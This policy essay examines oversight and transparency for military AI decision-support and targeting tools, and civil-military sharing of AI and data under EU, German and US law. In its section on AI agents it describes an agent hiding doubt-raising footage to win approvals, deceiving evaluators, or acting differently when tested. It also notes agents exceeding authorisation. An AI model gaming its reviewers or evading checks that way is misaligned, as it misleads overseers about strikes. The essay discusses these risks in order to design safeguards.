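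Writing reasons for 360 decisions a day, at 30 seconds each, would take the team three hours. Tired staff may paste the same sentence into every record. Investigators can compare the reason with the log of what the analyst opened, but if too much monitoring makes analysts expect punishment for every doubtful entry, they will learn to write entries that avoid blame. Nadibaidze reports an expert's view that records should not become extensive surveillance and that teams depend on trust.

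The AutoPractices Project compares records to aircraft "black boxes" and says users' findings should reach developers. If reviewers keep rejecting farm trucks that the program labels as rocket launchers, developers can correct the program before a less careful reviewer approves one as a target. Records alone cannot show whether a rejection was right, so someone still has to investigate what was there.

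### The power to stop and a way to carry on

People need the power to suspend decision-support software as well as to refuse its recommendations, because software that has made an error can still repeat it for the next shift. Under JSP 936, if a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The commander should know in advance who can order a suspension at any hour, and a junior officer who orders one in good faith should not have to fear the consequences.

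Suspending a system's recommendations can leave a camp less protected, and an enemy who learned what triggers a suspension might produce odd inputs to cause one. Overriding a machine also does not guarantee a better decision. The *Vincennes* crew rejected a correct identification. A unit might therefore allow an officer to stop recommendations immediately but require a second person's agreement before attacking something the system has identified as civilian.

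People are unlikely to stop a system they cannot work without. Practising another way of working makes them less dependent on it. British policy calls the methods staff return to when the technology fails "reversionary ways of working".

If 20 people with software now do work that once took more than 2,000, they cannot do all of it by hand when the software stops working. Commanders have to choose a smaller set of essential tasks, such as protecting their own troops and checking for civilians, and let the rest wait. They also have to keep enough skilled people to do these tasks by hand, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

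The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS. This shows that armed forces will spend training time to keep an old skill, but not how well targeting staff would perform without software. A unit could find out by running the same exercise with and without the software and comparing errors, missed targets and time taken.

### When a system can act as well as advise

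An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching databases, redirecting a camera and drafting an order. A person may still formally approve a strike, but the agent may take many actions before that person sees anything. The AutoPractices Project expects agents to require changes to some of its practices.

BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, an article on a company's website, argues that AI agents that combine data make existing standards of human control unachievable. It compares the human reviewer to a prosecutor who charges a suspect in good faith because a police officer has left out video that supports an alibi. The danger is real, but "unachievable" is too strong, because human analysts have always selected evidence for commanders, and courts address the problem by letting the defence look for what the police omitted.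 An armed force could keep a list of every source the agent opened or discarded, let reviewers search the original data, and assign a second analyst to look for evidence against the strike.

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that an agent pursuing a measurable stand-in for its real goal may ignore rare cases or learn to deceive its evaluators. If developers rewarded an agent for the share of its recommendations that people approved, it could learn to leave out footage that raised doubts. Reviewers would then approve more recommendations, and the system would appear to be improving. An agent that behaved differently when it detected a test could also defeat the planted-error exercise.

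In 2026, leading AI developers' own agents went beyond what the developers had authorised. A written instruction to stay within a task is therefore not enough. Engineers have to enforce permissions outside the model, through accounts and networks that make forbidden actions impossible, or at least very difficult.

At the camp, an agent could have permission to read the cameras and draft alerts, but no connection to the gun's controls. It should not be able to change the alarm's sensitivity, create accounts, edit its own log or lend its access to another agent. Its permissions could expire at the end of each shift. An officer could stop the agent by cutting off its access, without relying on it to obey a message.

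Even letting an agent move a camera affects the officer's judgement, because a camera pointed at one vehicle is not watching another. But if the officer had to approve every movement, they would again be approving too many things too quickly. Commanders could authorise harmless, reversible actions in advance within set limits, and require separate approval for actions that are hard to undo or that affect people outside the unit, such as sending a fire order. If an agent could send a fire order to an automated gun without a person's approval, the two together would amount to an autonomous weapon.

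These restrictions make agents slower and less useful. They also need constant maintenance because staff tend to grant extra access for urgent jobs and forget to remove it. Tighter permissions limit the harm a misbehaving agent can do, but they don't make its advice more accurate.

### Whether the measures only improve appearances

Even a critic who accepts all these measures could object that they mostly improve record-keeping. Officials would have training certificates, longer logs and a written reason for each approval, but the same strikes would go ahead. An AutoPractices expert raised a related concern about testing, that legal and ethical frameworks can become checklists that serve delivery of the product. The measures might also shift blame downwards, because it is easier to accuse an analyst who had training, time to review and a way to refuse than one who had none of them.

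The objection is strong against measures that a unit can satisfy by filling in a form, but weaker against those that can produce an unwelcome result whatever the unit thinks of its own procedures. For example, reviewers may catch only 20 of 50 planted errors. A count of working hours may show that staff could not have examined the targets they approved. An inspector may find that the supposed second source came from the same database.

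These exercises help only if a bad result has consequences. A force could decide before an exercise to halve the daily volume if the lower end of the range for the catch rate falls below 50 per cent, and to keep it there until the team does better. The team that caught 35 errors would pass, with a lower end of 56 per cent, but one that caught 30 would fail, with a lower end of about 46 per cent. Someone outside the unit should hold the answers and see the results, because a commander under pressure has a reason to choose easier errors or repeat the exercise until the score improves.

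Refusal rates depend on the quality of the software as well as on whether reviewers have real authority. A high rate may only mean that poor software gave reviewers more to refuse. A unit that approves thousands of recommendations without a refusal deserves an investigation, but its recommendations might have been unusually good. Testing whether reviewers refuse recommendations with known errors separates the effect of their authority from that of software quality.

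These measures cannot correct a bad policy on what reviewers should accept, such as a low standard of evidence or a high tolerance for civilian harm. The commanders' superiors, ministers and legislators are responsible for changing the policy, so they need to know what standard the reviewers applied.

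## How much of a military system's purpose can be made public

Legislators cannot tell whether a targeting tool is being misused unless they know what it is for. Voters also have an interest in knowing its purpose, but an enemy can read anything that voters can.

A ministry could honestly state what a target-ranking program is for without being able to explain how its model produces scores. Officials decide the program's purpose and can write it down. The scores are harder to explain because a neural network produces each one through more calculations than anyone can follow, and the simpler models that researchers build to explain the network are approximations. Even if the ministry published all of the program's code, readers might not learn which roads it is used to monitor.

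Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, similarly distinguish transparency about the product, such as its data and algorithms, from transparency about its development, which includes who made the decisions and what the system was for. They consider the second kind, also called traceability, essential for putting ethical principles into practice. The UK defence ministry funded their research.

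In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, distinguishes "internal transparency", which is what a force's own operators and commanders understand, from "external transparency", which is what a government shares beyond them. Most of the published lists of principles concentrate on the internal kind, including the American-led declaration of 2023, which calls for methods and documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit. Marijan also quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with tracing the critical steps of a system's process, without knowing what every "neuron" was doing.

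A military system's purpose is transparent only if an outsider can read a statement of it, but that outsider can be an inspector with a security clearance. The practical task is to decide which parts of the statement each kind of reader should see.

### A purpose statement for an invented tool

If the army had to write a purpose statement for the program that ranks vehicles at the guarded camp, it could label each entry "public," "cleared" or "internal." Anyone could read the public entries. Legislators and inspectors with security clearance could also read the cleared ones. Internal entries would stay in the unit's files, where an inspector could examine them but not copy them.

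| Field | Entry | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ranks vehicles approaching a military camp, so that the officer on duty knows which to examine first | Public | Attackers already assume that a camp watches its approaches |
| Place | The camp's name; vehicles within five kilometres | Cleared | The distance shows attackers where they can gather unseen |
| Users | Trained guard officers and their supervisors | Public | Job titles reveal no weakness |
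| People affected | Anyone driving near the camp, including farmers and aid workers | Public | People cannot complain about a system they have never heard of |
| Data, in general | Camera footage and reports of earlier attacks | Public | Broad categories identify no source |
| Data, in detail | Named datasets, allied reports and known gaps | Cleared | Names could expose an informant or break a promise to an ally |
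| Forbidden uses | Firing without an officer's order; identifying drivers; giving footage to the police | Public | An outsider needs these limits to recognise a breach |
| Alarm settings | The score at which a vehicle triggers an alert | Internal | An attacker could use the figure to stay below it |
| Responsible officer | The post and a contact address | Public | Complaints need somewhere to go |
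| Responsible officer's name | The person now in the post | Internal | Publishing it could put the officer in danger |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, place or task changes | Public | A date helps an enemy very little |

Most fields can have a general entry for the public and a precise one for cleared readers. The general entry still has to rule out some uses, and "supports base security" would rule out very few. The two entries could share a reference number, and an inspector could certify that the public entry fairly summarises the precise one.

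A tool that proposed targets along a whole front would need more secrecy. In the public entry, the army might say only that the tool helps artillery staff find enemy vehicles and weapons, leaving out the region and the units. Readers would still learn that the army had not approved it for proposing individual people as targets.

### Which fields secrecy protects

The best reason for secrecy is that enemies adapt. Suppose the camp's program catches nine in ten of the attackers' vehicles while they drive pickup trucks. If the attackers learned that it rates milk tankers as harmless, they could switch to tankers, and the same software might then catch almost none of them. Marijan adds that disclosing how a system works could show an enemy how to poison its data.

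Disclosure can also expose sources. If a ministry admitted that a tool used intercepted calls from one small town, people there would stop talking on the phone, and an informant might come under suspicion. Allies also share data in confidence. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). If Britain published details that revealed how Ukrainian units fight, Ukraine would have good reason to end the arrangement. But the two governments announced the partnership itself, so keeping an ally's confidence does not always mean hiding what the data is for.

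Officials can add that one purpose statement for a camp gives away little, but two hundred statements together could show which kinds of unit have a tool and which do not. A ministry could reduce this risk by grouping similar tools into one public entry or publishing some entries late, though either step would make the register less useful to voters.

These arguments are strong for places, detailed data and alarm settings, but weak for a general task, the people affected and the review date. Forbidden uses are harder to sort into either group. If the army announced that its program would never recommend an ambulance as a target, attackers might think of using one, but they would learn little new because the law of armed conflict already protects ambulances. If the army announced a ban on using the program in dust storms because dust causes it to make errors, attackers would learn when to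 attack. The army should therefore publish limits that protect people, and show only cleared readers the limits that reveal a weakness.

Occasionally a tool's existence is secret. The public then cannot see even a general entry for it, and oversight depends entirely on readers with security clearance.

### The double black box

In her book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks examines what those readers would face. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain in a podcast about the book, also called *The Double Black Box*, that the two boxes are official secrecy and the opaque AI inside it.

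Government secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to overcome. A government lawyer with a security clearance may still be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a model, while a university scientist who could examine the model usually has no clearance. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, reports that Deeks expects legislators to struggle to learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report. Legislators may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that Congress will look very hard, because both parties regard AI as vital to competition with China.

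Since the public cannot inspect secret systems, Deeks relies on others to do so on its behalf, including members of Congress, courts, inspectors general and the executive's own lawyers. She suggests adding an expert board with access to classified information, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews American counterterrorism programmes. She also proposes that Congress pass a law requiring the executive to report its high-risk national security AI, as it already reports covert action.

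Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, sees a practical difficulty with such reporting duties, which assume separate, identifiable events. A covert operation has a beginning, but a program that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to say which outputs it wants reported. One option is for the executive to report each new purpose statement, each change to one and each use that breaches one. A committee might then receive a few dozen notices a year instead of more outputs than it has time to read.

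Deeks wants the executive to practise "radical transparency" with the public as well, explaining why it uses AI in military decisions, how that use complies with international law and perhaps how it tests its data. Patel warns that such explanations could be boilerplate, and she is not optimistic given the agencies' tendency towards secrecy. But she is encouraged by a precedent in which Congress has required the executive to consider declassifying important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a court that supervises some American surveillance in secret. The published opinions, though often partly blacked out, have shown outsiders how certain programmes worked and whether agencies obeyed the rules.

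This is good evidence that officials can release more than they first claim, but weaker evidence that a ministry would describe its own tools frankly, because judges with no programme to defend wrote those opinions.

Overseers inside the executive are also vulnerable. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the privacy board, which left it without the quorum it needs for most formal work. The public may not notice when secret inspections stop or become a formality. To make this easier to spot, an oversight body could publish how many systems it examined each year, how many uses fell outside their stated purpose and how many it suspended. Those figures would reveal almost nothing about any one tool, but a year of zeros would give people reason to question the inspections.

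### Choosing an auditor and the grounds for withholding

An auditor from inside the ministry usually has better access and knows how a system is meant to work, but an outsider has less reason to protect the ministry's reputation. Blanchard and colleagues think the choice should depend on the risk, which for targeting tools favours an outsider with clearance. They also report that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, warns that it is "a red flag" if a supplier refuses an audit without a very compelling reason.

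Blanchard and colleagues observe that defence guidelines, where they express a preference, favour numerical measures such as accuracy. An auditor at the camp who relied on such measures could confirm that the program ranks 95 per cent of vehicles correctly and miss that intelligence staff now use it to record who visits a village leader. To discover this change in use, the auditor would have to interview users and compare their answers with the purpose statement.

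An audit before deployment can stop a system that breaks the rules but tells the public little, while a later report can tell people what happened but comes too late to prevent it. Detecting function creep requires a later audit, because a system may begin to serve a new purpose months after it passes its first audit.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend that when a ministry cannot disclose a fact, it disclose its criteria for withholding information. For example, it might say that it withholds locations while a unit is deployed and names of datasets when an ally has asked for confidentiality. Readers could not check each decision, but they could object to a bad criterion, and an inspector could check whether officials had followed it.

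Marijan is less hopeful about outside audits and does not expect third parties to certify military AI in the near term. She looks instead to binding rules, with governments sharing information about their policies and testing. She hopes for "translucency" in the systems that matter most. National inspectors with security clearances seem easier to arrange than international ones, because a government that will not show its targeting software to a rival may still show it to its own legislature's auditors.

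### What American inventories leave out

American civil agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI, under rules from the White House budget office. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI disclose some of their systems in these lists and in privacy assessments. The rules do not cover national security systems. They also exempt the whole Department of Defense from listing individual uses, so even its office software can stay off the lists.

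In October 2024, President Joe Biden issued a memorandum that required agencies to keep annual inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety. It had no provision for publishing them. Patel suggests that agencies release unclassified summaries of the inventories, or that Congress order them to. The memorandum did call for annual reports from the agencies' AI overseers, with public versions "to the greatest extent practicable". The governance policy that Trump ordered in June 2026 may change what future inventories contain.

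The gap in public disclosure is widest where mistakes do the most harm. Public lists show that a civil agency uses a chatbot to answer questions about forms, but no equivalent list shows whether the armed forces use a model to rank targets. Some omissions are justified, but a blanket exemption covers both the name of a payroll assistant and the data behind a strike, and officials never have to say which details would endanger anyone if published.

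### What Britain publishes and withholds

Britain has a better design on paper. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public register of software used by government bodies, including the Ministry of Defence. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. Ranking and scoring count as influence even if a person makes the final decision. The duty begins at the pilot stage.

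The policy defines members of the public "irrespective of their nationality or geographical location". On a plain reading, this includes farmers who drive past a British camp abroad, so the camp's ranking program would need a record. It would need one even if enemy fighters did not count as members of the public, because the program also scores everyone else on the road. The policy contains no general exemption for targeting.

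Officials may withhold individual fields of a record on the same grounds that would justify refusing a freedom-of-information request. They should first try a broader description, such as giving the kind of data instead of the dataset's name. If the ministry could not publicly confirm that a tool exists, it publishes no record. The rules do not cover bodies outside freedom-of-information law, including the intelligence agencies.

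One of the policy's two sample exemptions concerns defence. It says that details of the datasets could help hostile people evade the tool and endanger Britain's defence capabilities, and that officials weighed the arguments for and against disclosure. The other sample gives only "National security" as the reason. A reader can dispute the first explanation, but the ministry could give the second for any field it preferred to leave blank.

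The register held 125 records from across government when the OECD described it. The Ministry of Defence has published one for Textio, a writing assistant that improves its job adverts. The record names the team in charge and gives a contact address. ITPro's *Government says breach to AWS-hosted MoD AI recruitment tool* reports that the official assessment of Textio also included a warning that a data breach could have "concerning consequences" for defence staff. The ministry has therefore been willing to disclose a weakness publicly, at least in an office tool.

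Information about military tools reaches the public by less systematic routes:

- **Contract notices.** In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software over four years, mainly for Asgard, a programme to speed up the army's targeting. The campaign group Drone Wars UK drew journalists' attention to the notice, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. How much each company would receive was unclear.
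- **Answers in Parliament.** The defence minister Luke Pollard told an opposition MP that Project DEEP THOUGHT applies AI to intercepted radio and radar signals, and that ASGARD DECIDE combines intelligence, planning and target data, as reported in UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*.
- **Annual reports.** The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how 17 defence organisations, including the army and the navy, each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. It summarises those officers' yearly statements without naming any AI system in use.

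These disclosures weaken the claim that a system's general task must stay secret. A minister has told Parliament what ASGARD DECIDE combines and which decisions it supports. That is close to the "task" entry in a purpose statement. The public still lacks the other entries, especially those on the people affected and the forbidden uses, so it knows that the army has a targeting tool but not what would count as misusing it.

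The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that members of the panel that advises it on AI ethics asked for case studies that explain products' benefits and limitations and show who makes decisions. One published case, in *Case Studies*, concerns software that screens recruits and begins with the question "What is it for?" It refers readers to a library of similar tools, available through the ministry or its research partners. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the secrecy and weak safeguards around British military AI more generally.

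It is unclear whether any state tells its public more about AI in targeting than Britain does. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence (2025) released its reply to a freedom-of-information request about its own use of AI, but that ministry handles policy and purchasing and is separate from the armed forces. In the European Union, the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so its registration duties will not inform the public about them.

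### Whether a published purpose prevents function creep

Blanchard and colleagues warn that a project's social and political aims may change over time. At the camp, each change could look sensible. The guards start by using the program for vehicles near the perimeter, and then another base borrows it. Intelligence staff then ask for a list of vehicles and times, and use the list to work out who visits a village leader. The public statement still describes a program that ranks vehicles approaching a camp, and nobody outside the army has any reason to doubt it.

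Moving a system to a new place can be a form of creep even if its task stays the same. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert, where its earlier test results may be of little use. She reports that experts advise using systems only in the settings where they were tested and certifying them again before using them elsewhere. A purpose statement that specified the place would show when a system needed to be certified again, but someone would have to notice that it had been moved.

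Publishing a system's purpose has some value on its own. An analyst who receives an improper request can point to the forbidden uses, and a journalist with a leaked document can compare it with the official purpose, though both of these checks depend on luck or courage. Complaints can expose a misused benefits program, but secret systems rarely draw them because the people affected do not know that a score exists.

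An inspector can look without waiting for a leak. Suppose staff use the camp's program 5,000 times in a month and 2 per cent of those uses fall outside its purpose. If an inspector examines a random sample of *n* uses, and a share *p* of all uses is improper, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of uses are improper (*p* = 0.02) and the inspector checks 150 of them (*n* = 150), the chance of finding at least one improper use is about 95 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent are improper, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect habitual misuse than a single abuse. The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the sample, the records are complete and staff have not copied the data into another, unchecked program.

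Officials also must not be able to change the purpose secretly. A ministry could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full text of the secret statement. If the ministry first adds random characters to the text, the code reveals nothing about it. Any later edit would produce a different code, so an inspector could tell whether officials had rewritten the purpose after a questionable use.

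An inspector who finds a breach can achieve little by only writing to the commander responsible for it. Inspectors need authority to enter without notice, suspend the improper use and report to someone outside the chain of command. The ministry must also be able to approve new purposes, because forces find good new uses for existing systems. It could require a revised statement before the new use begins, or within a few days in an emergency.

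British disclosure is weakest on who checks a military system's use against its purpose. According to *Laying the Groundwork*, the senior officers for responsible AI ensure that their organisations have suitable processes, but they are not responsible for assuring individual systems or for how units deploy them. The document does not identify anyone outside those organisations whose job is to compare a system's use with its purpose. A military AI taskforce that began work in June 2026 has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Its published aims, which include processing intelligence quickly and integrating AI into military planning, are so broad that an inspector would struggle to name a use of intelligence or planning software outside them.

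## What happens when AI and data pass between civil and military bodies

When an army lends software to a flood-relief agency or a border force, different laws apply, and the people the software monitors are more likely to be citizens of the army's own country. A purpose statement can forbid such transfers, but banning all of them would keep useful tools from people in danger.

### What sharing offers and what it risks

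The case for sharing is easiest to make in disaster relief, because armies own satellites and aircraft that no county fire service could afford. In the FireGuard programme, which began in 2019, US National Guard analysts look for wildfires in data from military satellites. They send fire agencies unclassified alerts that show where a fire is burning, and the classified data stays with the military.

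Skilled people are scarce too. After a cyberattack on St Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor called in the National Guard's cyber specialists. The city could hardly have kept such specialists on its payroll in case of an attack. Sharing also saves a government from paying twice for software that does the same job.

But a body that uses another's data can come to depend on it. In June 2025 American hurricane forecasters learned that the military would soon stop sharing microwave data from its weather satellites. Some weeks later the military decided to keep sharing the data, but the forecasters could not have forced it to.

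The main argument for keeping civil and military AI separate concerns surveillance. Reconnaissance software examines everyone in an area, whereas police in a democracy normally need a reason to look closely at someone. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* describes how a police department may buy drones to find missing people and later use them for traffic enforcement, crowd monitoring and routine patrols. The article gives no figure for how many departments have done this, but the same drone can do all of these jobs.

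Soldiers are also poorly prepared for police work. They train to defeat an enemy, while police officers have to use as little force as they can and gather evidence that a court will accept.

Sharing can expose civilians to attack. Under international humanitarian law, a civilian building may become a lawful target if an army's use of it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that holds hospital records and also runs targeting software might meet that test, though an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to patients. Amazon said in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Civilian customers lost services. An Iranian news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the centres' alleged support for American forces.

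### Where European AI rules stop

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans a few uses and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both public bodies and companies.

*Recital 24* of the European Union's AI Act addresses several mixed cases that the word "exclusively" leaves open. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but do not create duties by themselves.

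| How the system starts | What happens next | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| For military use only | It stays in military use | No |
| For military use only | Someone uses it for relief work or policing, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it this way should make sure it complies |
| For both military and civil use | A supplier puts it on the market | Yes, though armed forces may still use it outside the Act |
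| For civil use only | Armed forces adopt it | Not to the military use |

The European Commission summarises the exemption more loosely, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes. A reader could take this to mean that a system built for the army stays exempt wherever it is used, which is wrong under the recital. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the Act applies even if the civilian use is brief.

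A relief agency that borrows a military system may therefore have to show that the system complies with a law its builders did not take into account. This could be hard because the Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document their training data, and Tech Policy Press notes that military systems may have been trained on classified data or data collected without consent.

The exemption for national security is easier to apply too broadly than the one for defence. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An interior ministry could claim the exemption by describing border surveillance as national security, and the Act does not require an outside body to confirm that description first. A court might later reject the description, and other laws, such as those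 on data protection, may limit what the ministry gains from the exemption.

Many of the Act's duties have also been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act, citing delayed technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties for high-risk uses such as border control now begin in December 2027.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", and countries that join it need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says the convention still covers dual-use systems intended for other purposes, and ordinary law enforcement where national security is not at stake. National security work must still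 respect international human rights law. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, and governments will make the initial decision about what their security interests are. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption".

### Germany's limits on soldiers and data

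The European rules concern AI systems, but whether soldiers may operate them at home depends on national constitutions. Under Article 87a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the armed forces may act for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. Article 35 allows any of Germany's sixteen states to request troops after a natural disaster or an especially serious accident. If the disaster or accident endangers more than one state, the federal government can send troops without a request, but it must withdraw them if the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, demands it.

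Article 87a also lets troops support the police against organised, armed insurgents who threaten the state's existence or its democratic order, if the police cannot cope alone. Either chamber of parliament can end such an operation. Neither article allows soldiers to take over ordinary border control.

The rules on technical help are less clear, because Article 35 also obliges all federal and state authorities to assist one another. Before the G8 summit at Heiligendamm in 2007, Tornado jets photographed protesters' camps at the request of the police. In 2017 the Federal Administrative Court held that a low flight over one camp had interfered with freedom of assembly. The court relied on how intimidating the jet was, so its reasoning might not protect protesters from a small drone they never notice.

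The Federal Constitutional Court applies a stronger test to data. In 2016 it ruled that an authority may generally reuse data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if the law could have allowed it to collect the same data for that purpose by equally intrusive means. The case concerned the federal criminal police, not the army. In 2023 the court found two state laws on automated police data analysis unconstitutional because they set too few conditions for intrusive searches.

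### One system in three uses

Suppose the German army has software that finds vehicles and people in drone footage. The army first uses it for reconnaissance on a mission abroad, then to search for stranded people after a river floods in Germany. Later the Federal Police want to use it at the border.

| Use | EU AI Act | Other main rules | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army reconnaissance abroad | Does not apply | Law of armed conflict; a weapons review if the software is part of a weapon | The defence ministry for the software; the Bundestag for an armed mission |
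| Flood relief | Applies | Article 35; data protection law | The defence ministry at a Land's request, or the federal government if several Länder are in danger |
| Border policing | Applies, unless the use is exclusively for national security | Article 87a; police and data protection law | The Federal Police and interior ministry, within powers set by statute |

During the flood, the duties under the AI Act depend on what the software does with the images. The Act imposes few duties if the software only maps flooded streets, but software that decides which families a rescue boat should reach first probably counts as high-risk, because that category includes software that prioritises the dispatch of emergency services. The approvals in the Basic Law concern the soldiers, so a Land could properly request a reconnaissance unit without anyone asking whether the unit's software can recognise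 a person on a roof.

Soldiers could not run the border operation, but the police could acquire the software and operate it. The Act treats systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control as high-risk, except those that check travel documents. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, the police would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public part of the EU database. A version that detected only vehicles might fall outside this category, even if officers then stopped everyone inside the vehicles.

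The campaign group Statewatch fears much more intrusive uses. Its *Cop out* found proposals in studies for EU institutions to use AI to detect "irregular travelling patterns" and to assign asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch says that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody is using AI for these purposes.

### American limits on soldiers

In the United States the main barrier is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law. It does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, such as the cyber specialists in St Paul. Congress has also authorised many exceptions, including for civil disorder, disasters and threats to federal property, according to a House report quoted in Vladeck's *The Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President's "Protective Power"*. The exception for civil disorder, the Insurrection Act, is so broad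 that speakers on a panel described in Brookings' *Domestic deployments after Trump v. Illinois* compared it to a nuclear option.

For flood relief, a governor would normally ask for federal help and the defence secretary or a delegate would approve it, although a local commander can act at once to save lives. Military intelligence units that want images of American territory generally must write a "proper use memorandum" stating what the images are for. The memorandum is close to a purpose statement, and it shows that armed forces can work with one.

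Courts and the executive also recognise an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act for actions with a mainly military purpose, such as keeping order on a base. Since April 2025 the government has created six "National Defense Areas" along the Mexican border by placing federal land under the control of military bases. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes in its opinion *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests* (2026) that soldiers may arrest trespassers in these areas, and just outside them if the trespassers leave before soldiers can catch them. Mirasola rejects this analysis in *OLC’s Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* (2026), arguing that it has no basis in the statute or case law.

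The opinion does not mention AI, but its reasoning could let the army use its own reconnaissance system for what is in effect border policing, without the transfer in the German example. If a strip of the border is a military base, using software to look for people crossing it counts as guarding a base.

The act is also hard to enforce. It is a criminal law, and the Office of Legal Counsel knows of only two prosecutions, both in 1879 and both probably ending in acquittal. The department that would prosecute a violation today is part of the same executive branch that deploys the troops.

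Civil lawsuits have had mixed results. In June 2025, a federal court found that California had not yet shown a violation by troops in Los Angeles, according to the court's later ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). On 2 September, the judge, Charles Breyer, found that the administration had broken the act. An appeals court blocked his decision two days later (Lord, 2025, *Appeals Court Temporarily Lifts Restrictions on Trump's LA National Guard Deployment*). The governor regained control of the National Guard on 31 December, but through a separate order on whether the president could take command of it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control*).

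### American data rules

The Posse Comitatus Act restricts soldiers' actions far more than the sharing of their data. Section 271 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defence secretary give police any information that the military collects in normal training or operations, if it may be relevant to a crime and other laws allow it. When it plans those operations, the military must also consider police information needs "to the maximum extent practicable". The last part of the section, reproduced in FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 271*, requires the secretary to ensure that relevant intelligence reaches civilian officials promptly, as far as national security permits.

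The starting point in German law is thus whether the police could have collected the data themselves, whereas in section 271 it is whether they could use it. Congress wrote the section long before software could search every frame of video from a training flight. A crew might once have reported a suspicious truck it happened to notice, but a program could now list every truck in the footage. The American rule helps to catch criminals whom the military sees by chance, but AI greatly increases what the military can detect this way.

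Agencies can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to location data that brokers sell to anyone. Defence Department rules for its intelligence units count information available "by subscription or purchase" as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

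The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data in bulk. It kept American locations in a separate database, which staff needed special permission to search. They had received that permission only five times in two and a half years. The arrangement shows that separate storage can work, but the agency set these limits itself and could change them. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

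AI makes such purchases more revealing. Ten analysts reading by hand could learn little from the location records of a million phones, but a model could pick out everyone who visited a clinic and then a lawyer's office. Anthropic cited this gap in the law when it refused to support mass surveillance.

### What changed hands in 2025 and 2026

Transfers of data, equipment and staff are the best documented. In March 2025 Reuters reported that two Pentagon intelligence agencies, which collect and analyse satellite images, were helping to watch the Mexican border. One confirmed that it had set up a task force for the work. AI could search these images for vehicles and people, as the Pentagon's software does abroad, but Reuters did not establish how much the agencies were using AI at the border.

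In February 2026 the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had let the border agency use an anti-drone laser near El Paso. Aviation officials then abruptly closed the city's airspace. Two weeks later, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the border agency. These incidents suggest that lending equipment without an agreed procedure can endanger both lender and borrower.

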